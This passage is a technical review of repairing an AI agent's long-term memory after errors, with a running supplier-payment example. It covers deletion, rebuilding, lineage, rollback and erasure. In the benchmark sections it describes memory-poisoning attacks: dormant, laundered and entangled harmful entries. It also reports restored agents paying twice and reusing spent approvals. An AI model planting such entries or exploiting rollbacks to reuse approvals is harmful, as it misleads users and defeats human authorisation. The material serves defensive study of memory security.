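Deleting 73% of derived memory is less drastic if the agent can write it again. Ameur and colleagues had the same model summarize each affected session again from the surviving turns and memories. They then asked questions whose supporting evidence had survived, and scored the answers by F1:

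| How the agent wrote its entries | Before removal | After removing 1% of turns | After rebuilding | Work needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From whole sessions | 27.8% | 13.8% | 27.9% | 169 sessions |
| From four turns at a time | 31.8% | 30.7% | 31.8% | 57 short windows |

Rebuilding the 169 sessions took 19 minutes on one GPU, which most companies could easily manage. But it was possible only because the original turns were still stored. If a company deletes its emails after 90 days, an agent rebuilding the March summary in August would have to work from other summaries, some of which may contain the same mistake.

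The F1 scores show that useful information came back, but they don't show that every rewritten sentence is right.

Writing from small contexts limits the damage in advance, and in this study it also gave better answers. But it takes more calls to the model. On two of the conversations, a smaller model needed 214 short calls instead of 38 long ones. The larger model produced 4,172 entries this way, compared with 2,229 from whole sessions, so there was more to store and search.

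Small contexts don't suit every entry, because an agent can't compare six months of deliveries by reading four messages. It could keep most facts in small entries and write comparisons only when someone needs them, without saving the results. A small context also wouldn't have prevented the original mistake, since "for this order" was in the same sentence as the 60 days.

Developers should also check how much context their software adds automatically. Mem0 gives its fact extractor the last ten messages by default. In a 60-message test, Ameur and colleagues asked Mem0 to forget the messages containing secrets, using the cautious lineage rule, and only 3 of the 130 memories remained.

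### How many derived entries are actually wrong?

In Chae and colleagues' supply-chain runs, only about a quarter of the entries derived from a corrected fact were wrong after the correction, and the rest were still true.

Suppose the company calls a supplier flexible if it meets at least two of four conditions: long payment terms, free returns, small minimum orders and fast delivery. The agent believes that Supplier A meets the first three and stores "Supplier A is flexible". If the agent then learns that the payment terms are actually short, Supplier A still meets two conditions, so the label is still right.

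Chae and colleagues call a set of parents a *certificate* if their values are enough to force the stored conclusion, whatever the other parents say. Free returns and small minimum orders are a certificate for "flexible". The researchers prove that repair can work with incomplete lineage under these conditions:

- The agent computed each conclusion correctly from its parents.
- The recorded links for each conclusion include a certificate.
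- After each correction, the software rebuilds everything that the recorded links reach, in order. When it does so, it reads all the parents of each entry, including those without a recorded link.
- The rules and the parents that each conclusion requires stay the same.

If the repair doesn't reach an entry, nothing in its certificate has changed, so the certificate still implies the same conclusion. When the repair reaches an entry, the software recomputes it from current values.

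In the longest chains, the links that a language model recorded reached only about half of all derived entries, but at least 95% of the wrong ones. Across all chain lengths, the same number of random links reached about two-thirds of the wrong entries. Repair with the model's links led to nearly as few wrong answers as repair with complete lineage, and it rebuilt 6.0 entries per run instead of 10.8.

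This is also a fair criticism of how Zhao and colleagues measured leaks. They count every derived entry as a leak if it stays in use, whether or not it is wrong. By that measure, 44–45% of derived entries would have leaked with the model's links, although those links reached at least 97% of the wrong entries.

Having DeepSeek choose the links used about 40 times as many tokens as avoiding the rebuilding saved. The saving also depends on conclusions having more support than they need. On the MemoryAgentBench questions, where each answer depended on a single chain of facts, 94–100% of the derived entries became wrong when a fact changed. Similarly, the Supplier A summary, profile and procedure all repeat the figure, so all three are wrong.

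Certificates work better for corrections than for erasure. An entry can stay true after a correction but still contain words from the removed source, which would be unacceptable if a user had asked the agent to forget them.

### Can an entry stay if it has another source?

Databases have a long-established method for this problem, called Delete and Rederive. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes it as first deleting everything that a change might affect, then restoring whatever still has support under known rules. A database can apply those rules exactly, but an agent's summary has no such rules, so someone has to decide what counts as support.

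*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method with a lenient test. The method keeps an affected entry if the entry's history leads back to at least one sound source, without checking whether that source supports everything in the entry. For example, a travel plan with a destination and a budget could stay even if the sound source supports only the destination. In the main experiment, 141 of 143 derived memories that might have needed removal passed the test, and the method quarantined none of them.

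Chae and colleagues adapted this test to their supply-chain runs. Every conclusion had at least one unaffected parent, so the test kept them all, and the assistant made as many errors as with no repair. Wang and colleagues designed the test for conclusions that any one source could support alone, but conclusions in the supply-chain runs often needed several facts together. The monthly summary would also pass the test, because its notes on the 29 other suppliers have sound sources.

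Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Unlearning*, face the same problem with a different tool. Their system keeps a graph of which entries came from which, and a count of references for each. When a user asks it to forget a memory, it does the following:

1. It puts the memory's identifier on a blocklist, so searches can no longer return it.
2. It follows the graph to the derived entries and marks the agent's reflections as outdated.
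3. It lowers the reference counts of shared entries and deletes any entry whose count reaches zero.
4. It deletes the original memory and its search data.

On three sets of medical questions, this reduced accuracy on the forgotten items from 68–84% to 14–30%. Accuracy on the retained items changed by no more than two percentage points. This is good evidence that the system can remove some items without damaging the others, but medical questions and answers probably mix their sources less than a business summary does.

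A shared entry that survives may still contain the wrong claim. The paper's formal definition avoids this by removing every descendant, shared or not, but that contradicts its description of reference counting. A blocklist of identifiers wouldn't stop the purchasing agent from writing "60 days" again, because the new entry would have a new identifier. The system retrains the model to stop it from regenerating forgotten facts, but that wouldn't help here because the agent got the figure from an email. The researchers also warn that their tracking may miss information that passes between agents through a shared knowledge graph.

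Storing smaller claims would help. If the monthly summary consists of thirty separate notes, each with its own sources, the software can withdraw the note on Supplier A and keep the rest. Chae and colleagues also suggest this, though they haven't tested it on ordinary written summaries.

### Can the agent work out the deleted claim again?

Removing the wrong entry and every memory derived from it may not be enough, because the agent could still infer the 60-day figure from its own payment records.

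In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested how often surviving records reveal a deleted fact. They designed 456 secrets and spread the clues to each through months of fictional conversation. In one example, a user asks an assistant to forget that a company hired a firm owned by its finance chief's wife. A contract still names the firm, a filing names its owner, and other messages show that she is married to the finance chief.

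Each secret had about eight clues, and no single clue was enough to reveal it. The researchers listed every smallest combination of clues that was. If D is the set of messages that state the secret and X is the set of deleted messages, the deletion succeeds only if

D ⊆ X, and X contains at least one message from every such combination.

Breaking every combination took three deletions on average and never more than five. The researchers tried this with five memory designs and four language models:

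| What they deleted | Secrets recovered through the assistant's own search | Secrets recovered when the model saw all surviving clues |
|---|---|---|
| The messages stating the secret, and everything derived from them | 17–77% | 85–99% |
| Ten more messages as well, chosen by a language model | 4–33% | 39–76% |

The first column of results shows that testing a repair by asking the agent can be misleading. The assistant often failed to answer because its search missed the remaining clues, and a differently worded question might have found them.

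The model had to choose its ten extra deletions from 20 messages that the system's search had picked for their similarity to the deletion request. Only about half of the clues were among those 20, because many mentioned the same people or firms in quite different words. Ten deletions should otherwise have been more than enough. In a smaller test, letting the model choose ten deletions from 60 messages instead reduced recovery by 12 to 24 percentage points. Deleting all 20 of the original messages reduced it much less.

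The study's secrets were true, and the researchers deliberately left evidence pointing to each one. A one-off misreading may have no other evidence to support it, but Supplier A's error left months of payment records, which the company can't delete because they are accurate.

Unlike a secret, an error doesn't have to be forgotten, so the company can label each of those payments as late. This is safer than adding a single separate note, because a search that finds a payment might not find the note.

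## How well does repair work in tests?

A good test of repair checks whether the wrong entries are gone, whether the correct ones remain, and whether the error returns. A repair can remove every wrong entry about Supplier A but also delete correct ones, or the agent might write the 60-day figure back a week later.

Most studies of repair leave out at least one of these. For example, Tan and colleagues don't report how many sound entries MemAudit deleted, and the MemTxn tests didn't include repeated faults.

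### A single score for repair

Munirathinam, who wrote memorywire, also built PurgeBench, a benchmark that combines the three checks into one score:

Recovery-Completeness = H(ER, UR) × RR

- **ER** (eradication) measures how much of the bad material is gone.
- **UR** (utility retention) measures how much of the sound material is left.
- **RR** (re-emergence resistance) measures how well the repair keeps the error from returning.
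- **H** is the harmonic mean, H(a, b) = 2ab/(a + b).

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two values, so perfect eradication can't make up for poor retention. Doing nothing removes nothing and wiping the store keeps nothing, so both score zero. An ordinary average would give each of them 0.5.

Suppose the company's store also holds about 900 sound entries from before March. After each repair, someone gives the agent a set of later tasks and counts how often the error stays away. With invented figures for that last test, the scores would be:

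| Repair | Eradication | Retention | Harmonic mean | Resistance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete only the entry of 3 March | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Reset the whole store to 2 March | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Correct all four wrong entries | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The last repair loses a quarter of its score because the agent sometimes infers 60 days from its payment history.

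Counting entries this way treats them all as equally important. A wrong payment procedure could easily do more damage than a hundred lost delivery notes, so a company should also look at which entries it failed to fix.

### Removing everything from an untrusted source

PurgeBench plants 30 harmful entries in a store. They fall into five classes, which Munirathinam calls direct, laundered, dormant, procedural and entangled. An entangled entry has a harmful instruction inside an otherwise sound memory from a trusted source.

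Munirathinam tested seven repair procedures on memorywire's SQLite store. The best deleted every entry whose source field listed an untrusted source. It eliminated the first four classes and scored 0.64. A set of content detectors from OWASP, a software-security nonprofit, scored 0.036, barely better than doing nothing. These detectors look for signs of injected commands and leaked secrets, but the planted entries were plausible false claims. They would probably miss "Supplier A's terms are 60 days" for the same reason.

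A score of 0.64 is low for a procedure that eliminated four of five classes. If the classes were equal in size, eradication would be 0.8, and with perfect retention and resistance the score would be 0.89. The procedure probably deleted some sound entries or let some errors return, but the memorywire paper gives only the combined score.

None of the non-destructive automatic procedures removed any entangled entries, because deleting an entangled entry also deletes the sound fact it contains. The monthly summary has the same problem, since it mixes one wrong sentence about Supplier A with correct ones. Memorywire's recovery tool quarantines suspicious entries from trusted sources so that a person can review them. It can also preview every change, and its deletions are reversible by default. Munirathinam suggests that a future tool could cut out only the harmful passage.

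These results need independent confirmation, since Munirathinam built both the benchmark and the system it tests. Munirathinam acknowledges this and has published the test code. The test is also small, so one entry changes the eradication rate by more than three percentage points.

### Can agents repair their own memory?

In PurgeBench, a fixed procedure does the repair. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MemSecBench*, gave the job to the agents. They tested 24 configurations, combining two agent programs (OpenClaw and Hermes), four memory systems and three language models. Each configuration went through 310 cases:

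1. The agent starts with a store of sound entries.
2. During an ordinary task, it meets harmful content and may save it. On average, the content ended up in memory in 84.2% of cases, and only those cases continue.
3. The researchers copy the store. On one copy, they give the agent a later task to see whether the harmful entry affects it.
4. On the other copy, they test repair. The prompt is the same in every case and doesn't identify the harmful entry, so the agent has to find it.

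Chen and colleagues judged the repair by comparing the store before and after. They didn't accept the agent's statement that it had deleted the entry, or even its call to the delete command, as evidence. This is sensible because a delete command can fail silently, as memorywire's does in Cognee.

A repair passed only if the harmful content was gone or neutralized and every required sound entry was still there in substance. The averages across the 24 configurations, counting only cases where the harmful content had reached memory, give this breakdown:

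| | Kept every required sound entry | Lost at least one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content removed | 56.1% | 30.2% | 86.3% |
| Harmful content still there | 6.4% | 7.3% | 13.7% |
| Total | 62.5% | 37.5% | 100% |

The target was gone after 86.3% of the repairs, but more than a third of those repairs had damaged something else, which checking only the target would miss.

An agent fails the retention test if it loses even one required entry. If a case had ten such entries and the agent had a 95% chance of keeping each, it would keep all ten only about 60% of the time. So although 37.5% of cases had some loss, the share of sound entries lost may be much smaller.

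The averages also hide very large differences. The table shows how often each configuration met both conditions. "Native" is the agent program's own file-based memory:

| Agent program and memory | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | MiniMax-M3 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, native | 46.3% | 70.2% | 87.5% |
| OpenClaw, Mem0 | 35.1% | 65.2% | 86.0% |
| OpenClaw, Mem0-Graph | 38.8% | 55.7% | 86.7% |
| OpenClaw, A-MEM | 87.6% | 89.4% | 93.3% |
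| Hermes, native | 37.1% | 47.3% | 51.2% |
| Hermes, Mem0 | 31.8% | 60.0% | 62.0% |
| Hermes, Mem0-Graph | 32.2% | 55.2% | 35.0% |
| Hermes, A-MEM | 21.2% | 48.9% | 24.0% |

With GPT-5.5 and A-MEM, repair succeeded in 93.3% of cases under OpenClaw but only 24.0% under Hermes. The two figures don't cover exactly the same cases, because each includes only those where the harmful content had reached memory. But each covers 267 of the 310 cases, so at least 224 are in both. Repair succeeded in at least 206 of these shared cases under OpenClaw and at most 64 under Hermes, so the choice of cases can't explain the gap. A developer can't assume that a memory system that repairs well in one agent program will do so in another.

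DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the three language models tested, judged all the repairs. On a sample of 500 records from the whole benchmark, it agreed with one human annotator 90.6% of the time and with another 91.8%. The scores show no sign that it favored its own work, since the DeepSeek agents scored lowest in all eight rows. Each configuration attempted each case only once, so small differences between the figures mean little.

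MemSecBench doesn't measure whether errors return after a repair, because the repair test ends when the researchers compare the stores. The agent gets no further tasks with the repaired copy.

### Does behavior recover after deletion?

In *MemPoison*, Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) removed the harmful entries from an agent's memory and measured whether its answers recovered. Their 1,227 cases include three kinds of attack: a single harmful entry, several entries that do harm only in combination, and an entry that has no effect until a particular situation arises.

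In the first test, they removed the harmful material from the entries the model received for a question, left everything else the same, and asked again. In the second, they deleted it from the store and reran the search, so that other entries could take its place:

| Attack | Harmful answers before removal | Harmful answers after removal | Harmful answers that became correct, first test | Harmful answers that became correct, second test |
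|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single entry | 37.4% | 1.1% | 95.7% | 96.4% |
| Several entries | 86.2% | 1.8% | 88.9% | 90.5% |
| Dormant entry | 53.9% | 3.0% | 92.2% | 93.1% |

The two columns of harmful answers come from the first test. They cover only runs where the harmful material had entered memory and the search had passed it to the model. The two recovery columns cover only those runs where the answer was harmful before the removal. The 96.4% is therefore the share of harmful answers that became correct, not the share of all attacks that were repaired.

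These figures are much better than MemSecBench's 56.1%, but the researchers had several advantages over an agent repairing its own memory:

- They knew which entries were harmful, and they removed every record that the store had made from them.
- They left all other entries alone, so the repair couldn't damage anything.
- The correct information was still in the store. If "60 days" had overwritten "30 days", deleting it would have left the agent with no terms at all.
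- They tested only the question that each case was designed around.

The MemPoison results are best read as a rough ceiling on what deletion can achieve in cases like these. Even with these advantages, 4% to 10% of the harmful answers in the second test didn't become correct. In the first test, when several entries had caused the harm, most of the answers that didn't recover were mixed or unclear, and few were still harmful.

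Gao and colleagues scored answers by how closely their words matched the correct and harmful versions. The scores agreed with human reviewers' judgments on 87% of sampled answers, and most disagreements involved ambiguous answers.

Behavior can also improve without any repair. When Gao and colleagues tested Mem0 and MemGPT with 500 records of history instead of 50, harmful answers became 11 to 25 percentage points less common, probably because the search had more trouble finding the harmful entries among so many others. A company that judged its repair only by the agent's behavior could mistake such an improvement for success, so it should also inspect the memory store.

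### Do these results apply to innocent errors?

Planted entries are good for testing repair because the researchers know exactly what they added. Errors that build up slowly and by accident differ from planted ones in several ways, most of which make repair harder.

#### The source may be trustworthy

PurgeBench's best procedure deletes everything from an untrusted source. But Supplier A is a real supplier and its email was accurate, so deleting everything from Supplier A would also remove its correct bank details and delivery times. If the company distrusted the writer instead, it would lose nearly everything, because the purchasing agent wrote most of the memory store.

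#### Nobody has a list of the errors

Eradication is the share of wrong entries that have been corrected, so measuring it requires knowing how many there were. If the company corrects four wrong entries, it can't tell whether there were four or ten to begin with.

It could estimate the total by having two people review the store separately. If one finds a errors, the other finds b, and m appear on both lists, the total is roughly

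N ≈ ab/m.

If one reviewer finds 20 errors and the other finds 15, with 10 in common, the store probably contains about 30. Together they have found 25 different errors, so about five remain. The estimate assumes that all errors are equally easy to find and that the reviewers miss them independently. But both may overlook an entry as plausible as "60 days", so the true total is probably higher.

#### The error has had time to spread

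MemSecBench tests repair on the memory store just after the harmful content arrived, before the agent has written months of summaries and procedures from it. *MemoryDojo* (2026) comes closer to testing a slow error by following one planted entry through many later sessions. The entry still affected behavior in those sessions, and how far it spread varied substantially between memory systems. The study leaves systematic testing of defenses to future work.

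#### Innocent errors don't hide

Innocent errors should in some ways be easier to repair than deliberate attacks. An honest misreading is often stated openly, so a search for "60 days" would find most of the Supplier A entries, whereas an attacker may split a harmful instruction across several entries or keep it dormant. Nobody is trying to put the error back after the repair either, though an agent that misread one email may misread the next.

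### Tests without planted errors

Some benchmarks cover errors or decline that nobody planted, but they don't test the repair of persistent memory. *Recovery-Bench* starts agents partway through a task, with the history of an earlier failed attempt. GPT-5 underperformed when it started these tasks from scratch but did significantly better in the recovery version. This suggests that recovering from mistakes is partly a separate skill, so a model's ordinary scores alone aren't enough to judge whether it suits repair work. However, the benchmark only covers the history of a single task.

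*ShiftBench* (Zhang, 2026) measured how well different ways of managing memory recover after conditions change. For simple word-matching methods in one setting, the correlation between rankings on long-run accuracy and on recovery was −0.30, so methods that were more accurate in the long run tended to rank slightly lower on recovery.

Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, come closest to the slow decline of an agent's memory. They ran ten memory systems through computer-generated histories, mostly of 50 sessions, in which facts changed and similar facts accumulated. The table compares two of the systems, both using the GPT-6 Luna model. One keeps the raw history and searches it, while the other keeps rewriting a limited memory:

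| What went wrong by session 50 | Raw history | Rewritten memory | What a repair would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts no longer in memory | 0% | 97% | An old version or the original source |
| Drop in accuracy on facts still in memory | 37 points | 17 points | Better search |
| Changed facts answered with an old value | 54% | 4% | A reliable way to find the current value |

Restoring an old version would help with only the first problem. In the other two, the right information may already be in the store, and rolling back could remove it.

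To find out which repair an agent needs, Zhu and colleagues ask the same questions under three conditions. A₁ is the agent's accuracy with its own memory and search. A₂ is its accuracy when a perfect search picks entries from the same memory. A₃ is its accuracy when it receives the relevant passages from the original history. Then:

- search errors = A₂ − A₁
- writing errors = A₃ − A₂
- errors in using the information = 1 − A₃

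If the three accuracies were 50%, 80% and 95%, search would account for 30 points of the error, writing for 15 and use for 5. The company should then fix the search before restoring old entries. Zhu and colleagues treat the results as a guide to the likely cause, not an exact breakdown.

Direct questions may also overstate how well a memory works. Accuracy fell when Zhu and colleagues tested the same facts through tasks, such as drafting an email. Most of the failed replies still looked complete, and only a minority asked the user for the missing information. After a repair, the company should therefore ask the agent for Supplier A's terms and also have it schedule a test payment to the supplier.

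Zhu and colleagues' main experiments measure the decline but don't try to reverse it. A useful next test would let agents work through such a history, give an investigator only the resulting complaints, and score the repair on eradication, retention and resistance. Repeating the test after 10, 50 and 200 sessions would show how much a longer detection delay reduces the score.

The same experiments show that upgrading the model can damage memory. Zhu and colleagues replaced the model at session 30 and compared each run with one that kept the old model. Most systems lost few or no extra facts, but for one that rewrites its memory, the share of stored facts lost was 64 percentage points higher with the new model. Anyone who upgrades the model behind such a memory should save a snapshot first.

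## What does restoring memory leave unrepaired?

Suppose the company has corrected all four entries about Supplier A, and the agent now schedules the supplier's invoices for day 30. Six months of consequences remain outside the memory store:

| Consequence | What the company can do | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| The agent paid six invoices 30 days late | Pay interest | A supplier that trusts the company less |
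| It emailed Supplier A to expect payment on day 60 | Send a correction | An email that people have already read |
| It wrote "60 days" in the accounting system | Correct the record | Reports that used the old figure |
| Another agent copied the figure into its notes and cash forecast | Correct the notes and rerun the forecast | Spending that relied on the forecast |
| A manager moved orders to Supplier A because of its long terms | Tell the manager | Contracts with Supplier A |

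The company can easily pay the interest. If each of the six invoices was for $20,000 and the rate is 8% a year, it owes 6 × $20,000 × 0.08 × 30/365, or about $790, for the 30 days. The manager's decision is much harder to correct, and the manager may not remember that the payment terms came from the agent.

### Restoring a state and compensating for an action

Restoring returns something to its earlier state, while compensating adds a second action that offsets the first. A refund, for example, gives the customer the money back, but the bank statement shows two transactions and the customer has gone without the money for a while.

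*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever is undoing the action must be able to write that state back without help. And no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A private memory entry can meet all three, but an email that Supplier A has received fails the last.

Waghmare and Sufi also sorted 536 agent tools by how reversible their effects are. Of the 203 that do more than read, they put only 31 in the class for exact restoration and 115 in the least reversible class. These are draft labels. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, 75 ratings matched the draft and 67 put the tool in a less reversible class.

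Restoring a business record can also destroy other people's work. In Waghmare and Sufi's file tests, restoring a saved copy erased whatever a colleague had added since. A merge kept the colleague's additions when they were in a different paragraph from the agent's edits, but left overlapping edits unresolved. If a clerk added a new bank account to Supplier A's accounting record in June, restoring the whole record from March would delete it, so the company should change only the payment terms.

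Software can plan some compensation in advance. In a *saga*, an established database method, each step of a long task has a compensating step, such as canceling a booking. If a step fails, the software runs the compensating steps for the steps already completed. *SagaLLM* (2025) applies this to teams of agents. Ding and colleagues point out that it works only where a compensating step exists.

*Cordon* (2026) describes a more cautious design that holds back external actions until software has checked the whole task. This would stop an agent from paying for half an order, but it probably wouldn't have stopped the late payments to Supplier A, because each one matched the terms in memory.

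Before rolling anything back, the company should at least know which effects the rollback won't undo. The system in *Task-State Governance* (2026) shows the user a preview that marks those effects. For Supplier A, the preview would list the six payments and the emails.

### How can a rollback cause new faults?

Ding and colleagues warn that if an agent reverts its memory without tracking its external actions, it may repeat a payment or restore a revoked permission. They base this on experiments by Zheng, Yang and colleagues in *ACRFence* (2026).

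Zheng and colleagues had an agent transfer money through a simulated bank. They saved the agent's state just before the payment and restored it afterwards. The restored state had no record of the payment, so the agent paid again. It paid twice in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of the 10 without one.

The bank was set up to catch duplicate payments by recognizing reference numbers it had seen before. Ordinary software reuses the reference when it retries a payment, but the language model made up a new one each time. A reference built from fixed facts, such as the supplier's name and the invoice number, should let a bank catch the repeat.

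The evidence on permissions is thinner. Zheng and colleagues tested single-use approvals that the agent had already used, not permissions that someone had withdrawn. After a restore, the agent held the approval again, and a service that checked only the approval's signature accepted it in both attempts. A service that kept a list of used approvals rejected every reuse.

Restoring memory could bring back a withdrawn permission in the same way. If a manager had lowered the agent's payment limit from $50,000 to $5,000 in May, the snapshot of 2 March would still contain the higher limit. It is safer to keep permissions outside memory and have the payment system check them for each payment.

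Marking a permission as withdrawn in memory may not stop agents from acting on it. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) found that two memory systems ranked a revoked policy above its replacement in every scenario tested. Agents that read those results took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials.

Zheng and colleagues restored a task in progress, not a six-month-old memory store. A reset to 2 March would make the purchasing agent forget far more payments, but most of those invoices should no longer be in its inbox. The risk of paying twice is greatest if the agent relies on its own notes to decide what it still owes.

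Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, looked for a wider range of faults in 1,735 runs on five agent platforms. They restored one randomly chosen checkpoint (a saved state of the agent's work) in each run and checked for five kinds of mismatch. The examples here apply them to the purchasing agent:

| Mismatch after the restore | Example | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint left something out | The agent's notes go back to March, but its payment scripts stay as they were in August | 67.2% |
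| The restored parts come from different moments | A note records that the payment procedure passed its test, but the procedure is an older, untested one | 28.2% |
| The outside world has changed | A restored mailing list includes an employee who has since left | 11.4% |
| A repeated step turns out differently | The agent rejected an invoice the first time and now approves it | 67.7% |
| The agent has no record of an external action | It pays an invoice twice | 2.3% |

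The shares count mismatches that could have affected the task, not cases of actual harm. The last figure is low mainly because few test tasks involved outside services.

An agent can't avoid the last mismatch just by changing when it saves its records. Wu and colleagues interrupted 96 workflows between an external action, such as a payment, and the saving of its record. Recovery failed in 90 of them when the agent acted before saving, and in 93 when it saved before acting. Acting first risks a duplicate payment, and saving first risks a payment that the agent has recorded but never made.

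According to *Resume Means Resume* (2026), three major agent frameworks document three incompatible meanings of "resume," so a platform's promise that work can resume doesn't settle the matter either.

### Logging external actions and not repeating them

Zheng and colleagues propose to keep a separate log of external actions, which a rollback leaves alone. Their design, ACRFence, would work like this:

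1. Whenever the agent does something irreversible, software outside the agent records the tool, the details of the request and the response.
2. After a restore, the software compares each new request with the log. A small language model separates details that normally vary, such as a request number, from those that show what the agent intends, such as the amount and the recipient.
3. If the new request means the same as an old one, the software returns the recorded response and doesn't send the request again.
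4. If the request differs in substance, the software blocks it until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the work.
5. If the agent tries to reuse an approval, the software tells it that the approval has already been used up.

After a reset to 2 March, the purchasing agent might find an invoice from 10 April and no record of paying it. The log would show a payment on 9 June, and the agent would get the original receipt instead of paying again.

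Zheng and colleagues tested the faults but hadn't yet built ACRFence, so its error rate is unknown. It could wrongly treat a second genuine invoice from Supplier A for the same amount as a repeat, so the comparison should include the invoice number.

The log needs an entry before each action as well as after it. If a crash leaves only the first entry, the software can check with the bank whether it received a payment with that reference before trying again. This closes most of the gap that Wu and colleagues found, if the bank supports this check.

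The same log can help with compensation if it also records which memory entries led to each action. The company could then list every payment based on the "60 days" entry instead of searching six months of bank statements. Ding and colleagues call this property "rollback traceability".

### Will an old memory work with a new model?

By August the company may have changed the agent's model, prompt or tools. *The Rollback That Couldn't*, a blog post on tianpan.co, describes a team that restores last week's prompt after a fault. The old prompt refers to a tool that another team has since renamed, and it leads the agent to misread notes written under the newer prompt. Nobody has tested this combination. The post gives no measurements, but restoring an old memory beside a newer prompt carries the same risk. If the payment tool was renamed in June, a procedure from March would still call it by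 its old name.

Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, measured what happens when one model reads another's memory. Two small models, Llama and Qwen, each stored 48 invented histories, both as free-form notes and as facts in a fixed format. Each model then answered questions from its own store and from the other's:

| Reader and memory type | Own store | Other model's store |
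|---|---|---|
| Llama, notes | 37.6% | 47.5% |
| Qwen, notes | 47.2% | 33.9% |
| Llama, fixed format | 84.6% | 84.5% |
| Qwen, fixed format | 98.8% | 98.8% |

Llama did better with Qwen's notes than with its own, mainly because Qwen's preserved more of the history. About 80% of the shortfall in accuracy with notes came from information that the writer had left out or damaged, which no later reader could recover. The fixed format suited these questions unusually well, so it may work less well for ordinary business notes. But it would suit payment terms, because the agent could store the number of days and the orders they apply to in separate fields.

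Agents that search by meaning can also miss entries after an upgrade to the search model, because the new model converts the same text into different numbers. When Goyal and Ray converted the whole store to a newer model, accuracy rose by 11.9 percentage points. When they converted only half, it rose by 5.0 points, and the software gave no error message. A company that restores old entries should therefore rebuild the search index for all of them.

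Repairing the notes required the original history. A model working only from the existing notes never restored 90% of the accuracy that the new model achieved with its own notes. With the original history, Qwen reached that target for 34 of 48 histories, at a typical cost of about $0.76. Llama reached it for none because it ran out of output space each time.

A snapshot should therefore include more than the memory. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends saving the agent's configuration, the versions of its tools and any steps needed to convert the memory format. The company can then test the restored combination on a copy before using it.

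#### What if the memories helped train the model?

Suppose the company had also trained the model on six months of the agent's payment records. The model might still tend to choose day 60 even with a correct memory, because restoring its memory doesn't change its weights. The company could go back to a model saved before that training, or train it again without the faulty records.

Removing the influence from the trained model is less reliable. Ding and colleagues cite research in which a rephrased prompt brought back supposedly removed information, and a finding that the result depends on the order of the training stages, which a company may not have recorded. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recommends retesting the agent even after reverting to an older model, because caches and other agents may still carry the influence.

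### Keeping history and erasing personal data

Repair depends on keeping old text, but people may have good reason to want that text gone. Ameur and colleagues examined the code of Mem0 2.2.1 and found that it keeps a second, unencrypted database of raw messages and each memory's history. When someone deletes a memory, Mem0 writes the deleted text into that history. This helps undo a mistaken deletion, but it also keeps information that the user may have wanted erased. Mem0's changelog also lists a fix for a reset command that removed the history table but left old messages behind.

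Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people require an organization to erase their personal data in many circumstances. Its exceptions include data that the organization must keep by law or needs for legal claims, but it has no general exception for data that might help with a future rollback. Article 19 generally requires the organization to tell anyone it gave the data to about the erasure.

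The regulation protects people, not companies, so it wouldn't normally cover "Supplier A's terms are 30 days", but it would cover an email with a sales manager's name and phone number.

#### Redaction and cryptographic erasure

Anthropic's memory stores offer *redaction*, after which an auditor can still see who changed an entry and when, but not what it said. Redaction also has to remove any plain hash of a short text. A five-digit door code, for example, has only 100,000 possible values, so anyone with the hash could try them all and find the match.

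*Cryptographic erasure* destroys the key to encrypted text instead of the text. Every copy encrypted under that key becomes unreadable at once, including copies in backups. But if each entry has its own independent key, a summary that repeats the erased text stays readable.

Ameur and colleagues' system, Linera, addresses this by linking the keys. It computes the key k of a derived entry as

k = HKDF(k₁, k₂, …, kₘ, F(S, t))

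Here k₁ to kₘ are the keys of the entry's parents, t is the entry's tag, S is a master key, F computes a secret value from S and t, and HKDF combines these inputs into a new key. To erase an email, Linera changes S so that S can no longer produce the email's key. Without that key, nobody can compute the keys of the summary or of the profile and procedure that the agent derived from the summary.

Ameur and colleagues tested this with 71 secrets that a user had asked the agent to forget. They assumed an attacker who later obtained every file and all the current keys. The attacker recovered 70 secrets after ordinary deletion, 67 when each entry had an independent key, and none with Linera.

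The methods leave different evidence for a later audit:

| Method | What becomes unreadable | What an auditor can still see |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | Possibly nothing, if histories and backups keep copies | Possibly everything |
| Redaction | The text of the chosen version | Who made the change and when |
| Independent keys | Every encrypted copy of the entry | Derived entries, which may repeat its text |
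| Linked keys | The entry and everything derived from it | Which entries existed and how they were linked |

With linked keys, an auditor could see that an email led to a summary, a profile and a procedure, but couldn't read the words "for this order", so nobody could prove from the store how the mistake arose. Chen, Feng and colleagues advise investigators to isolate the suspect entries and record their lineage before deleting anything. That makes sense for a wrong entry, but a company can't use it to delay a valid erasure request indefinitely.

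A rollback can also undo an erasure. If someone had their phone number erased in May, restoring the snapshot of 2 March would bring it back. The company therefore has to keep a list of erased entries, recording only their identifiers, and delete those entries from every restored snapshot before the agent starts work. Cryptographic erasure makes this step unnecessary, but only if the snapshot doesn't include the old master key.

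As a reasonable compromise, Goyal and Ray suggest keeping an encrypted copy of the original history where policy allows, with limited access and a clear schedule for deleting it.

### Who may order a rollback?

Rolling back a whole store can erase other people's corrections and bring back old permissions, so it shouldn't be open to everyone who uses the agent. Zheng and colleagues consider an employee who misuses a rewind feature to reuse a manager's approval.

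A company could sensibly let the agent undo its own latest write, let the person responsible for supplier records correct single entries, and require a second person to approve a reset of the whole store. The log should record who ordered each rollback, who approved it and why.

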